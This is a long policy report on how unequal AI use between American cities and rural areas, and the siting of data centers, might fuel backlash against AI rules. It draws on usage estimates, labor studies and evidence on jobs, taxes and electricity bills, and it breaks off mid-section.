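# Geographic inequality in AI's benefits and the risk of backlash against AI governance

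## What is a backlash against AI governance?

AI governance is the laws, standards and public decisions that steer how and where people build and use artificial intelligence. A policy backlash is widely noticed resistance provoked by a change in policy or an attempt at one. A backlash against AI governance would therefore be public resistance to the rules on AI, and it would show up as laws being repealed, weakened or disobeyed.

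One reason to expect such a revolt is geographic. People in cities use AI far more than people in the countryside, but companies plan to put about two-thirds of their new data centers in the countryside, according to *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas, Despite More Facilities* (Tilton, 2026), an article for the rural news site The Daily Yonder. A data center is a building full of computers that train AI models or run online services, including AI.

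A company named Fundamental Data wants to build a large data center with its own natural-gas power plant in Tucker County, West Virginia, between the small towns of Thomas and Davis. Both towns used to live off coal and timber and now depend on the arts and outdoor tourism. According to Brookings, a Washington research institute that featured the towns in a podcast series, the plan took them by surprise and came to light through an application for a power plant. *Welcome to the new digital divide* (GZERO Media, 2026) reports that voters in Monterey Park, a suburb of Los Angeles, approved an outright ban on data centers in June 2026.

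The suburb's residents are probably about twice as likely to use AI. *Measuring AI Diffusion Across U.S. Geographies* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates from Microsoft's usage data that 32.9% of working-age people use AI in metropolitan counties and 16.2% in the most rural ones. These are averages for types of county, not measurements of the two places, but the same team puts West Virginia among the states with the lowest use.

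Sources define "rural" differently. The usual American scheme classifies whole counties, so a soybean field on the edge of a metropolitan county counts as metropolitan. A metropolitan county contains an urban area of at least 50,000 people or has strong commuting ties to one. Tilton calls every other county rural. The Microsoft team calls those with urban populations of 5,000 to 49,999 "micropolitan" and only those with smaller urban populations "rural." AI use in micropolitan counties is 21.8%, so the size of the urban-rural gap depends partly on whether they count as rural. In this report, rural means outside a metropolitan area unless a source defines it differently.

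### From grievance to repeal

The worry is that a gap like the one between Tucker County and Monterey Park could end up weakening the rules that are supposed to keep AI safe. That takes five links:

1. AI's benefits and burdens fall unevenly across places.
2. People on the losing side notice and resent it.
3. They blame somebody.
4. They blame the rules or the rule makers, and not only the companies.
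5. A politician or a campaign turns that blame into repeal, weaker rules or a refusal to comply.

A backlash against AI governance needs all five conditions. People who never wanted a chatbot may not feel its absence as a loss, so the gap Microsoft reports may not cause resentment. People who do feel cheated may blame the company doing the construction, and then they will probably ask for more rules. Anger at a rule can have no political effect for years if no politician finds it worth using.

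Tucker County is a useful test because it has gone through most of this chain. In 2025 West Virginia passed HB 2014, which moved the approval of large data centers to the state and sped it up. This is preemption, in which a higher government's law stops a lower one from making its own. Under *West Virginia Code §5B-2-21B*, counties and towns cannot apply their own zoning, noise, lighting or land-use ordinances to a data center that the state has certified. Most of the property tax also goes to the state. *Data Center Opponents Score Wins Even as Governor Signs ‘Microgrid’ Bill* reports that the law largely united a county where longtime locals are often at odds with newer residents and owners of vacation homes. So people there did blame the rule makers. But the few attempts to fix the law in the next year's session failed, News From The States reported, and a resident, Amy Margolies, complained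 of "empty promises".

Tucker County residents revolted to regain local controls that HB 2014 had taken away. Because the law concerned where data centers may go, this was a backlash against AI governance in the broad sense. Had it succeeded, though, AI companies would have faced more restrictions. Anyone citing the revolt as a warning about safety rules would have to explain why people who want more control over a data center would want less control over the models it runs. One possible explanation is that people who come to distrust the state government on one issue also distrust it on others, but the Tucker County case doesn't show whether this happens.

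### The rules in question

AI safety rules are the part of AI governance aimed at severe harm from the most capable models. They include published safety frameworks (a company's written plan for handling dangerous capabilities), incident reports and audits. Their main subjects are frontier developers, the companies that train those models. The chief examples are:

- California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, which covers safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblowers.
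- New York's RAISE Act, a similar law that takes effect on January 1, 2027.
- Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers.
- The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, a much broader law that includes duties for makers of general-purpose models.
- The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.)

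Preemption is also an issue at the federal level. In May 2025, Congress was considering a bill to override state AI rules and stop their enforcement for ten years. That December, Trump signed an executive order that threatened to deny federal funds to states with the most burdensome AI laws.

A backlash would weaken the legitimacy of AI rules before it lost them any votes. Legitimacy is the public's acceptance that a rule was made properly and that people ought to follow it, even if they dislike it. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) defines it similarly, as a widespread belief among those subject to power that it is exercised rightfully, and separates it sharply from performance. The paper's main example is social media. The platforms made it far easier to speak and organize, but they still faced a crisis over why a handful of firms should decide who gets heard.

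Abiri writes mostly about the power of AI systems and the companies behind them, but the argument also applies to the laws that restrain them. An audit requirement could prevent a disaster every year and still strike people as something that officials and AI companies arranged among themselves. Abiri's remedies are to make the rules in bodies the public already sees as authoritative, explain them in terms people recognize, and give people a real chance to challenge them. It was clear enough who made HB 2014, since an elected legislature passed it, but Tucker County lost its means of challenge.

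### What people are angry at

Commentary on "the AI backlash" tends to conflate anger at the technology, the companies, decisions about where to put data centers, and safety rules. People can be angry about one of these without being angry about the others.

Anger at AI is common, and it overlaps with resentment of AI companies. GZERO Media reports a Gallup finding that 31% of Americans aged 14 to 29 feel angry about AI, up nine points from a year before, while excitement fell to 22%. The blog post *Artificial Debates* cites a survey of nearly 3,000 British adults in which 68% expected AI to benefit mainly the wealthiest households and corporations, and only 10% expected the working or middle class to benefit. In that survey, 85% wanted stronger laws to make AI safe.

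The fiercest anger is about particular pieces of land. Marketplace's *Wary of data center health impacts, some rural Alabamians are fighting back* (2026) reports that in Lowndes County, Alabama, where a proposed facility could cost as much as $33 billion, yard signs against it outnumbered campaign signs days before the November 2026 midterms. Darbro recounts how two Kentucky farmers, Ida Huddleston and Delsia Bare, turned down $26 million for their land. These fights also happen outside the countryside, and Tilton found that only about a quarter of local restrictions on data centers were in rural areas. They may not be only about land, since Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) treats them as a proxy for wider anxiety about jobs and daily life. If that's right, opposition to a data center doesn't by itself show what people are angry about.

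Hostility to safety rules comes from a different group, and people with signs in their yards play little part in it. *A Populist Backlash Over AI is Brewing in America* (Lissner, 2026), an essay by a foreign-policy scholar, attributes the push for fewer AI rules to the Trump administration and its allies in Silicon Valley.

The mix of anger behind a backlash matters because different kinds call for different policies. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, described the problem in an interview with ChinaTalk. People who fear for their jobs want AI systems kept out of the workplace, but would have little objection to companies building stronger models for internal use. People who worry about catastrophe find models that companies run only internally among the most frightening. A law written for one group could make things worse for the other.

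Anger at the technology, the companies and the sites can also lead to more regulation. In September 2025, residents of Wiscasset, Maine, learned of plans for a $5 billion data center on town-owned land. Tilton reports that talks with the developer ended up costing the town nearly a quarter of a million dollars in federal money for affordable housing. The plans collapsed, and newly elected officials then proposed a 180-day moratorium on data centers for the November 2026 ballot. The town would have to use that time to write permanent rules. Richard Davis, who helped found a local opposition group, hoped for something that "really restricts data centers in the town of Wiscasset".

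Those would be rules on land use, which are very different from audits of frontier models. Some advocates try to connect the two. *AI backlash is brewing* (2026), from the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), presents the anger over data centers and the unease about frontier models as symptoms of one failure of governance, and calls for shared safety standards, disclosure of risks before release and independent audits. This is an advocacy group's argument about what the anger should lead to, and it is weaker evidence of what the people of Wiscasset want.

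### Who expects a backlash, and against what

Many writers predict a backlash against AI, but far fewer predict one against rules on AI. In late 2025, Lissner gathered more than 300 Americans to talk about foreign policy and found that they wanted to talk about AI's effects on their children, jobs and electricity bills. Lissner expects a populist revolt to follow, thinks it would endanger "America's AI ambitions", and recommends more regulation as part of the answer. Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) had made a similar forecast based on the history of cars, television and the internet. In each case, promoters promised wide benefits, problems piled up and the public called on government to step in.

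*Artificial Debates* considers this sort of forecast naive. It argues that a coordinated political movement will harness the public mood and demand a ban on AI instead of careful regulation, because radical slogans beat moderate ones in democratic politics. Its precedent is Prohibition, when the United States banned alcohol even though many people liked it. Such a movement might well sweep aside existing safety rules, but it would do so by demanding much harsher restrictions, not deregulation.

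Different sources each make part of the case for expecting a backlash. IHRB compares AI with the trade liberalization of the 1990s, when gains spread thinly across whole countries hid heavy losses in particular towns, and those towns lost trust in both governments and companies. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes an opening for politicians, because safety advocates preferred to work behind the scenes and industry lobbyists and populists are filling the space they left. Weinberg's *U.S. AI-labor protests could eventually resemble the French Yellow-Vest protests* draws the comparison that most people have in mind when they raise this subject. But the protests Weinberg imagines are about jobs, while the yellow vests first protested a planned fuel tax increase that would have raised their own costs. A law requiring AI incident reports would not directly raise people's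 costs in that way.

Polls support those who doubt there is a backlash against AI governance. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of public opinion in several countries, finds strong support for regulating AI, with most people preferring safety to innovation and public authority to self-regulation by companies. People's views depended more on how risky they thought AI was than on their ideology. In the United States, majorities of both Republicans and Democrats think the government has done too little, according to The New Republic's *The AI Backlash Is an Opportunity for Democrats*. These findings have an obvious weakness, since respondents can favor a rule in the abstract without having to accept its downsides.

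Leicht raises a different doubt. He told ChinaTalk that catastrophic risk will struggle to become a big political issue because the warnings are either too abstract or come too late. If he is right, safety rules may be too obscure to provoke a backlash. That would also give advocates a reason to leave the rules obscure, and Leicht warns them in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* against building a popular movement they could not control.

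AI rules could also lose support among people who like AI and use it every day. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that as people, businesses and armies come to depend on AI, restraining it will do more immediate harm, and the public may broadly support carrying on. According to Microsoft's figures, more of the people who use AI every day and like it live in places like Monterey Park than in places like Tucker County.

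## How unevenly are AI's benefits spread between cities and the countryside?

The best evidence on AI use in American cities and the countryside comes from county estimates that Misra and colleagues at Microsoft's AI for Good Lab published in May 2026. The estimates measure "AI user share", the proportion of people aged 15 to 64 who actively use AI tools. This share is 16.7 percentage points higher in metropolitan counties than in the most rural ones, or about twice as high. The estimates don't show who is better off because of AI, which is much harder to measure.

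### How Microsoft made the estimates

The raw material was a record of what people do on Microsoft's software. Turning it into a figure for every county took six steps:

1. Microsoft collects anonymized usage records, mostly from desktop and laptop computers. The team kept only users with at least 90 minutes of activity in a month, to filter out bots and passing visitors, and calculated what share of them used ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot or another major AI service.
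2. The team assigned users to counties by their internet addresses. An address gives only a rough location, so someone near a county line can end up on the wrong side of it.
3. Many counties have too few users for a reliable figure. A statistical model therefore combined each county's own records with the rates in neighboring counties, the pattern across its state, its age mix and its type (metropolitan, micropolitan or rural).
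4. In 268 of the 3,143 counties, bad location data or similar problems spoiled the result. The team replaced those figures with a simpler estimate based on age and state.
5. The team adjusted every county for how many residents own computers and smartphones and use broadband, because the records mostly miss AI use on phones.
6. The team multiplied all the figures by one factor so that their average matched Microsoft's national estimate of about 31%.

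The third step matters most for rural areas. In the model, a county's rate of AI use is the sum of a national baseline, an effect for its age mix and type, an effect for its state, an effect it shares with its neighbors, and random noise. The sum is on a log-odds scale, which keeps every estimate between 0 and 100%. The more users a county has, the more its own records count. The estimate for Maricopa County, Arizona, which contains Phoenix, comes mostly from its own records, while the estimate for Harding County, New Mexico, which has 635 residents, comes almost entirely from its neighbors, its age mix and its rural status.

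The smallest counties are hard to use as evidence of an urban-rural gap because their estimates depend partly on their being labeled rural. The model estimates the label's contribution from rural counties that do have data, so the rural average is more reliable than the estimate for any one small county.

Misra and colleagues tested the model by removing one state at a time and predicting its counties from national patterns alone. The predictions correlated at 0.88 with the full estimates and missed by 2.0 percentage points on average, which is small next to a gap of 16.7 points. But the test covered only the 1,602 counties with more than 10,000 regular Microsoft users, so it left out the places where the estimates depend most on the model. It also compared the predictions with the model's own full estimates, because nobody has independent data on AI use by county. In a second test, on the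 five largest states, smoothing across neighboring counties improved the predictions in California, Florida and Pennsylvania but not in Texas or New York.

Microsoft's users may not resemble everyone else, and some of them opt out of data collection. The records also include little data on people who use AI mainly on their phones, so the fifth step adds them back by formula. If the formula is wrong about rural phone users, the rural figure will be off. Commuting could also exaggerate the gap, because someone who lives in a rural county and uses ChatGPT on an office computer in the city may count toward the city, although the team did replace the figures for some counties that seemed to have too many records for their resident population.

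The measure also ignores how heavily people use AI. Its 90-minute threshold covers all time on the computer, not just time spent on AI, as Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes about Microsoft's national figures. Someone who occasionally asks a chatbot for a recipe can therefore count the same as a programmer who works with one all day. If people in cities also use AI more heavily, the real gap is wider than two to one.

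These problems could probably change the gap by several points, but they would eliminate it only if they were very large and all biased it in the same direction.

### College towns and old industrial cities

Among US counties with at least 10,000 working-age residents, the 15 with the highest rates of AI use all have a college or university. In Williamsburg, Virginia, home to the College of William & Mary, 73.2% of working-age people use AI, according to Route Fifty's *Report shows steady, yet uneven, AI adoption across US* (2026). Harrisonburg, Virginia, and Madison County, Idaho, follow at 67.5% and 67.2%.

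The most likely reason for high AI use in college towns is that students are young. In Madison County, 46.4% of residents are between 18 and 24. Misra and colleagues found that AI use rises steadily with the share of residents in that age group, and that counties with the highest share have more than three times the AI use of those with the lowest. Microsoft planned to repeat the study during the summer to see how far use falls in college towns when students leave, which would help separate the students' effect on AI use from the town's.

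AI use is also high in some small college towns, so the divide is not simply between city and countryside. Four of the five Kansas counties with the most AI use have a major university (Joslyn 2026, *Insight Kansas*). Among them are two small-town counties, Crawford at 35.2% and Ellis at 31.4%, which are near or above the national average for metropolitan areas. The ten Kansas counties with the least AI use are all rural and well below 15%.

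Cities differ from each other almost as much as they differ from the countryside. Among the 35 largest metropolitan areas, AI use ranges from almost 40% in Washington, D.C., to just over 25% in Pittsburgh, according to Axios' *AI adoption splits along urban-rural lines* (2026). Pittsburgh is much closer to the average micropolitan county (21.8%) than to Washington. Misra and colleagues note that many of the low-ranked metropolitan areas are older industrial or slow-growing regions. If low AI use breeds resentment, some of that resentment should appear in old factory cities as well as in rural areas.

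Differences in the kinds of jobs people do probably explain part of the gap between cities and the countryside. Controlling for county type, age and income, Misra and colleagues found that counties with more jobs in professional services, information, finance and health care used AI more, while those with more jobs in manufacturing, farming, construction and mining used it less.

The gap also exists within states. In Minnesota, 28.4% of working-age people in metropolitan counties use AI, compared with 13.1% in rural counties (Axios, 2026). The state's cities lag behind other American cities, and its rural areas lag further behind.

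The link between AI use and party looks different at the state and county levels. Lichtenberg (2026), in *America’s new AI map shows something surprising*, observes that several of the states with high AI use, such as Texas and Utah, are among the most Republican. Joslyn, looking at counties, finds AI concentrated in Democratic-leaning cities and college towns while Republican rural areas go without. Both can be true, since the heavy users in a Republican state may live in its Democratic cities. The county pattern is the one that would matter for a rural backlash.

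### How much of the gap is really about place?

Rural residents tend to be older and poorer than people in cities, which would explain some of the difference. Juan Lavista Ferres, Microsoft's chief data scientist, who helped produce the estimates, told Lichtenberg that "even controlling for all those factors, you still have a big gap". Neither he nor Lichtenberg gives its size. The technical paper controls for county type when it studies industries, but it doesn't estimate the urban-rural gap after controlling for age and income.

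It isn't clear what accounts for the remainder either. Lavista Ferres told Route Fifty that lower trust in AI in rural areas may play a part, but that the team sees only correlations. Weak broadband and the mix of local jobs are other possible causes. The cause matters for the risk of backlash because a bad connection shuts out people who want AI, while those who avoid it out of distrust may not miss it.

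Heavy users of AI don't necessarily view it favorably. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Axios that college-aged people are both the heaviest users of AI and among its loudest critics.

### What Anthropic's index adds

Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, has published its own map of AI use. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, analyzed a million conversations on the Claude.ai website and worked out a score for each US state and more than 150 countries:

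AI Usage Index = a place's share of Claude use ÷ its share of the working-age population

A score of 1 means that a place uses Claude as much as expected for its population. Washington, D.C., scored 3.82 and Utah 3.78, well ahead of California. Both also rank near the top of Microsoft's table, which is some evidence that the two companies' data reflect real differences in use.

The two measures show gaps of very different sizes, though. By Lichtenberg's figures, 40.6% of working-age people in Washington, D.C., use AI, about 1.3 times the national rate, and Utah's rate is only about 1.15 times the national one. Part of the reason is probably that Microsoft counts people while Anthropic counts use, so one heavy user can add many conversations to a state's total. Claude's users also differ from AI users in general, with computer and mathematical tasks making up 36% of the conversations Anthropic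 sampled. Anthropic's index covers only its own website as of August 2025 and leaves out businesses that connect to Claude through their own software. It also has no data below the state level, so it can't directly show the gap between cities and the countryside.

The Claude usage scores are most useful for comparing countries, which differ enormously. Israel scored 7 and Singapore 4.57, against 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria. Richer countries use Claude much more and use it differently. More than half of Indian use was for coding, compared with about a third worldwide, while high-use countries spread their use over education, science and business. People in low-use countries were also more likely to hand Claude a whole task, while people in high-use countries were more likely to work through it with Claude, even after the researchers controlled for the kinds of task.

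Microsoft's newer data show the same divide between countries. Its September 2026 update covered 147 economies, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the update, gives figures for the second quarter of 2026. In that quarter, 28.8% of working-age people used AI in the richer countries of the Global North and 16.2% in the Global South, and the gap was widening. The same report puts the United States in 21st place, at 33.0%. The average for the Global South is the same as Microsoft's estimate for the most rural American counties one quarter earlier.

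It is much less clear whether rural areas lag as badly in other countries, because both companies' international figures are for whole countries. Lavista Ferres, who grew up in rural Uruguay, told Lichtenberg that a technological divide between city and countryside is normal in many places. That is plausible, but it's his impression rather than a measured result.

The gap might also be temporary. Appel and colleagues note that electricity took more than 30 years to reach American farm households after it reached the cities, and that personal computers took about 20 years to spread from their first buyers to most homes. AI is spreading faster than either did. Still, even a temporary gap could last long enough to cause resentment.

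### Using AI and gaining from it

How much people use AI doesn't always show how much they benefit from it. A patient in Harding County benefits without using AI if a distant doctor uses it to see more patients. A copywriter in Manhattan may use a chatbot all day while clients pay less for the work than they used to.

The direct evidence of AI's benefits is mostly about individuals. Lichtenberg mentions a controlled experiment on consultants' productivity, and a high-school dropout near Vancouver who used AI tools to help triple his cleaning company's revenue to nearly $1 million in a year. If everyone who used AI did that well, the gap in use would become a large gap in income. Appel and colleagues argue similarly that if productivity gains are larger in countries with high adoption, which is still an assumption, the benefits may go mainly to places that are already rich.

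Smith thinks rural areas might need AI more than cities do, for example because they are short of doctors. If so, an hour of AI use in a rural clinic could be worth more than one in a city law firm, and the gap in use would understate what rural areas are missing. But Axios adds that the medical advice people get from AI isn't always good.

Because data on gains are lacking, economists often measure exposure, which is how much of a job's work AI could do or speed up. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, estimated in 2024 that about 32% of urban workers and 21% of rural workers were exposed to generative AI. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *The Urban-Rural Divide in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, cite these figures as a sign that AI may widen the divide. The urban-to-rural ratio is about 1.5 to one for exposure, compared with two to one for actual use in the United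 States. The jobs people do may therefore not explain the whole gap in use, though the comparison is rough because the figures cover different countries and define rural differently.

Workers exposed to AI may gain or lose from it. They gain if it makes them more productive and there is more work to be had, and lose if it replaces them. Tran and colleagues try to settle which will happen by distinguishing AI from automation, such as industrial robots. Automation replaces routine work, much of which is in rural regions and small towns, while AI affects analytical and office work, most of which is in cities.

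The study scores each region's exposure to automation by multiplying each industry's share of local jobs by how far automation has advanced in that industry. It scores exposure to AI the same way, using occupations instead of industries. It then compares employment and wages across 120 regions over six years, allowing the effects to differ between urban and rural regions and controlling for fixed differences between regions and for shocks that hit all regions in the same year.

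One study finds that a typical increase in exposure to automation by robots (one standard deviation) lowers the share of people with jobs by about three percentage points in rural regions. The loss in cities is more than a third smaller because displaced workers there can find other work more easily. A similar increase in exposure to AI raises wages by about 2.6% to 2.8% and has little effect on employment. Cities gain more because they are more exposed to AI.

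The study can't show that any of this has happened. Tran and colleagues call their 120 regions an "illustrative calibration". They name no country or specific survey behind the numbers, and they explain where researchers could get labor-market data "in empirical applications". They also report that the regions passed a test for differing trends before the technology arrived, but later list completing that test as future work. The study is best read as a proposal for how to investigate the question, with numbers chosen to show how the method works.

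A 2024 International Monetary Fund working paper by Huang compared US commuting zones between 2010 and 2021 and found that employment rates fell more in zones with greater exposure to AI. The losses were mostly in manufacturing, low-skill services and middle-skill occupations. The data end before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so they cover an earlier generation of AI that couldn't write a report or a working program.

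### Could the cities lose more?

The same exposure could instead hurt cities, because most of the people who lose out if AI replaces office workers will live there. *AI is primarily a blue state problem* (Bove, 2026) reports a Brookings analysis that ranked counties by the share of their workers in jobs AI could handle. The most exposed included Manhattan, the San Francisco Bay Area and the county around Seattle, and 62 of the top 100 voted Democratic in 2024. Brookings expects some of the most agitated voters of the AI era to live in the most exposed counties.

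There is some evidence from Beijing that this sort of loss has begun. In *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected about five million online job advertisements from 2018 to 2024. They used five AI models to estimate how much of each occupation's work generative AI could do, and combined the results into a score for each neighborhood. The central technology, finance and business services districts had the highest scores.

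They then compared wages before and after the release of ChatGPT, using each neighborhood's 2018 score so that later changes in the job market couldn't affect it. Wages fell by about 13% for each standard deviation of additional exposure. They suggest this happened because AI made skilled tasks such as coding and copywriting easier for less skilled people, and because educated workers kept crowding into the same neighborhoods to compete for the remaining work.

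Several checks support the study's result. Neighborhoods with high and low exposure had similar wage trends in 2020 and 2021, and only two of 500 random shuffles of the exposure scores gave a stronger result. But there are reasons for doubt. Average wages in the most exposed neighborhoods peaked in 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out, and Beijing was also going through a crackdown on technology companies, the pandemic and a property slump. The estimate held when the researchers controlled for all three, but by 2024 the effect had shrunk to about half its 2023 size and was no longer statistically significant. The study also uses advertised wages, which may differ from what employers pay.

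The study compares neighborhoods within Beijing, so it offers little evidence about the countryside. Wages held fairly steady in the least exposed neighborhoods and fell in the most exposed ones. If something similar happened across a whole country, the wage gap between cities and rural areas would narrow a little without rural people becoming richer.

If AI cuts the pay of analysts and programmers, the angriest people may be city dwellers who use it every day. Rural people may then have little reason to envy them, contrary to the usual view that rural people will resent cities that grow rich on AI. This leaves out what rural areas gain or lose from data centers, which doesn't depend on who uses AI.

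Measuring gains is harder than measuring use, partly because Microsoft's records show when someone opens a chatbot but not whether that person then got a raise, did the same work in less time or lost a client. Finding out whether AI is leaving rural counties behind would require tracking wages and output for years in places with high and low use, and separating AI's effect from the other differences between places like Williamsburg and Harding County. Misra and colleagues have published their county estimates, so the data on use for such a study already exist.

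## What do the places that host data centers gain and lose?

A data center can change a county's finances even if hardly anyone there uses AI. The county supplies land, power and water, often with a tax break, and expects jobs and tax revenue in return. Until 2026 there was little careful evidence on how this bargain turns out. Hicks notes in *Data Centers and Local Job Creation* that earlier analysts mostly described the industry or put its spending into models that assume a certain number of jobs per dollar.

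### Where companies build

The United States has more than 3,000 working data centers and over 1,500 more in development. Seets and Radde (2026) found in the Pew Research Center's *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas* that 87% of the existing centers are in urban areas, while 67% of the planned ones are in rural areas.

The two-thirds figure depends heavily on what counts as rural. Pew used the Census Bureau's classification, under which thinly populated land on the edge of a metropolitan county is rural. The Daily Yonder's *Mapping rural data center development finds growing opposition* uses the usual county definition, under which a place is rural if its county is outside a metropolitan area. It found that only about 6% of operating data centers were rural in June 2026, along with 12% of those recently approved or under construction. The two analyses also use different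 databases, and Pew's includes land that companies are holding for later. Still, many of the new data centers that Pew counts as rural are probably going up on the outskirts of metropolitan areas. Developers have proposed more than 113 data centers in nonmetropolitan counties, so places farther out may get more soon.

Colocation companies, which rent data center space to many firms, such as banks and hospitals, build in cities because those customers can't tolerate delays. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft can build "hyperscale" campuses for their own computing almost anywhere. Rice Business' *Data center location decisions focus on cost and proximity, not job centers* describes a study of 2018 and 2019 data in which cloud companies favored thinly populated regions with cheap electricity, land and construction.

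AI has made the availability of power even more important in choosing data center sites, and Data Center Frontier's *The Rural Data Center Boom Comes Into Focus* now ranks it above network delay. A large facility can use as much electricity as 80,000 homes and cover more than 1,000 acres, according to Georgia Tech's *Data Centers Are Booming. Who Benefits?* The Daily Yonder found that half of rural data centers were within about four miles of a major high-voltage line. Northern Wisconsin, which lacks such lines, has attracted few proposals. NYU Tandon's *Inside the Urban Machine* reports that closed coal plants near cities also attract developers because the plants still have grid connections.

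Tax breaks seem to matter less than power in determining where companies build data centers. At least 35 states offer tax breaks for data centers. *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets* (Bahar and Wright, 2026) describes companies as first ruling out places without the power and fiber-optic cables they need, and only then comparing costs and incentives. A tax break may therefore decide between two suitable counties, but most can't make up for a missing power line.

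### Jobs and wages

It's hard to tell how a data center affects a county's economy because companies choose where to build. Counties that got one were often growing faster than others beforehand, so simply comparing the two groups would overstate the data centers' effect on growth. The 2026 studies handle this problem in different ways and reach different answers.

*Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities* (Yue and Zeng, 2026) compared counties before and after their first data center opened with similar counties that had none. Employment rose by about 0.9% more in the first three years, and by about 3.5% in the longer term. Wages eventually rose by 5% and the number of businesses by 4.7%.

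Bahar and Wright found a similar result in a May 2026 draft. For each of 93 counties that got a first large data center between 2008 and 2024, they combined counties without one into a "synthetic" county whose employment had followed the same path beforehand. After six years, the real counties had 4 to 5% more private-sector jobs than the synthetic ones, or about 4,400 extra jobs in the median county, although a hyperscale campus usually employs only 50 to 200 people on site. Ma (2026), in *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States*, sums up the research as showing gains of 3.5 to 5% over five to six years.

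The upper end of that range no longer has much support. Bahar and Wright have since expanded their sample to about 1,500 facilities and compared places where companies built data centers with places where they announced one and then canceled it. This is a stricter test, because the canceled sites had attracted developers too. Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* reports that employment rose by 56% in data processing and 43% in telecommunications, which comes to only about 100 to 200 jobs in a typical county. Wages didn't change. The earlier figure of 4,400 covered all private-sector jobs, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable, but the revised brief doesn't report a comparable gain across the whole economy. The new comparison also has weaknesses, since it relies on only 52 canceled projects and some companies may have canceled because the local economy was getting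 worse.

In *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026) estimated that between 1995 and 2020 a county's employment rose by 3.9% for roughly every 2.7-fold increase in its cumulative data center revenue. To try to separate the effect of data centers from that of the county's recent economy, they used data center growth predicted from two older features, the county's distance to a long-distance fiber connection and its share of the country's urban college-educated population in 1980, combined with the growth of data centers abroad. When they compared counties only with others in the same state, the estimate fell to 2.6% and was no longer statistically significant.

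The 1980 measure is also questionable, because cities with many graduates have prospered for reasons unrelated to data centers. In a revised version, Alvarez and colleagues instead used places where the terrain had made long-distance cable routes cheap to build and places with access points to the cables. They still found gains in jobs and wages. However, Bahar and Wright cite a study of Texas by Hicks that found no measurable effect on total employment. The average county probably does gain jobs, but the increase may be smaller than 3.5%.

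The gains seem to shrink or vanish in thinly populated places. Yue and Zeng found that employment rose by 4.1% and wages by 5.5% in metropolitan counties, while the effects in less populous counties were negligible. Georgia Tech reports only a small fall in unemployment in those counties. Cities already have the contractors, engineers and equipment suppliers that a data center needs, but a rural county has to bring many of them in from elsewhere, and the money paid to them leaves the county. So few data centers have opened in rural counties that the studies could have missed a small gain, but they offer no evidence of a large one.

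This also helps explain why developers' job forecasts can be so much higher than the measured effects. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) explains that the usual models count jobs at the site, jobs at suppliers, and jobs created when workers spend their wages. The total depends on how much money stays in the area. Even the construction work often goes to specialized contractors from elsewhere, according to Oklahoma State University Extension's *The Economics of Data Centers*, and it ends when the building is finished.

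### Home prices and property tax

Data centers seem to raise home prices. Bahar and Wright's revised estimate is an increase of 2 to 5%, and Alvarez and colleagues still found an increase when they compared counties within the same state. Higher prices benefit homeowners on paper but hurt renters and first-time buyers.

Property tax is potentially the biggest benefit for a rural county, because a building full of servers is worth a lot and needs few public services. Loudoun County, Virginia, which is part of the world's densest cluster of data centers, is the extreme case. *Welcome the Plants, Question the Abatements* (Hill, 2026), a draft by a student intern, estimates that data centers supply roughly 38% of the county's general-fund revenue.

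Relying on one taxpayer is risky for a small place. Vantage Data Centers is building a $15 billion campus in Port Washington, Wisconsin, a town of about 13,000. Prescott Balch, who advises communities on data center deals, says the campus accounts for half of the tax base. He told The Daily Yonder that everyone else's tax bills would double if that revenue disappeared. Rural governments also have fewer officials to negotiate with a company that has a large legal team.

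### Electricity bills

Regulators set a utility's prices in three steps. They decide how much money it may collect to cover its costs and earn a profit. They divide this amount among groups of customers, such as households, shops and factories. Then they turn each group's share into charges, including a price per kilowatt-hour (kWh).

A data center can shift costs onto households when regulators divide the cost of the power system among groups of customers. *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (2026) points out that a data center uses little of the low-voltage network that serves homes but does need power plants and long-distance lines. Regulators traditionally pool the cost of these and divide it according to how much each group uses, for example when demand is at its peak. Households may then pay for part of a power line that the utility built for the data center. The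 University of Florida adds that large data centers can hire experts to argue for the split they prefer.

A data center can also lower everyone's bills. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $100 million a year and sells 1 billion kWh, so that each kWh carries 10 cents of fixed cost. A data center that buys another 500 million kWh without needing new equipment cuts this to 6.7 cents. If the utility has to spend an extra $50 million a year on plants and lines to serve it, the cost stays at 10 cents. Above $50 million, other customers pay more unless regulators charge the difference to the data center. (These figures are invented for simplicity.)

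In *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) argue that data centers have mostly lowered electricity prices so far. Because companies may choose states where they expect cheap power, the researchers compared states by the length of interstate highways that the government planned for them in 1947. That length helps predict where companies built data centers but shouldn't otherwise affect electricity prices. They estimate that residential prices fell by about 0.4% for every 10% increase in data center capacity, and by 6% for the average customer between 2019 and 2024. However, the highway plan is only a moderately strong predictor, and Watten and Blanford work for EPRI, the power industry's research institute. According to Latitude Media's *Studies say data centers don't raise rates*, researchers at Columbia also found that prices fell, after inflation,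 in the places where demand grew fastest, but one of them warned that this depended on supply and on how regulators divided the costs.

Other researchers have found increases:

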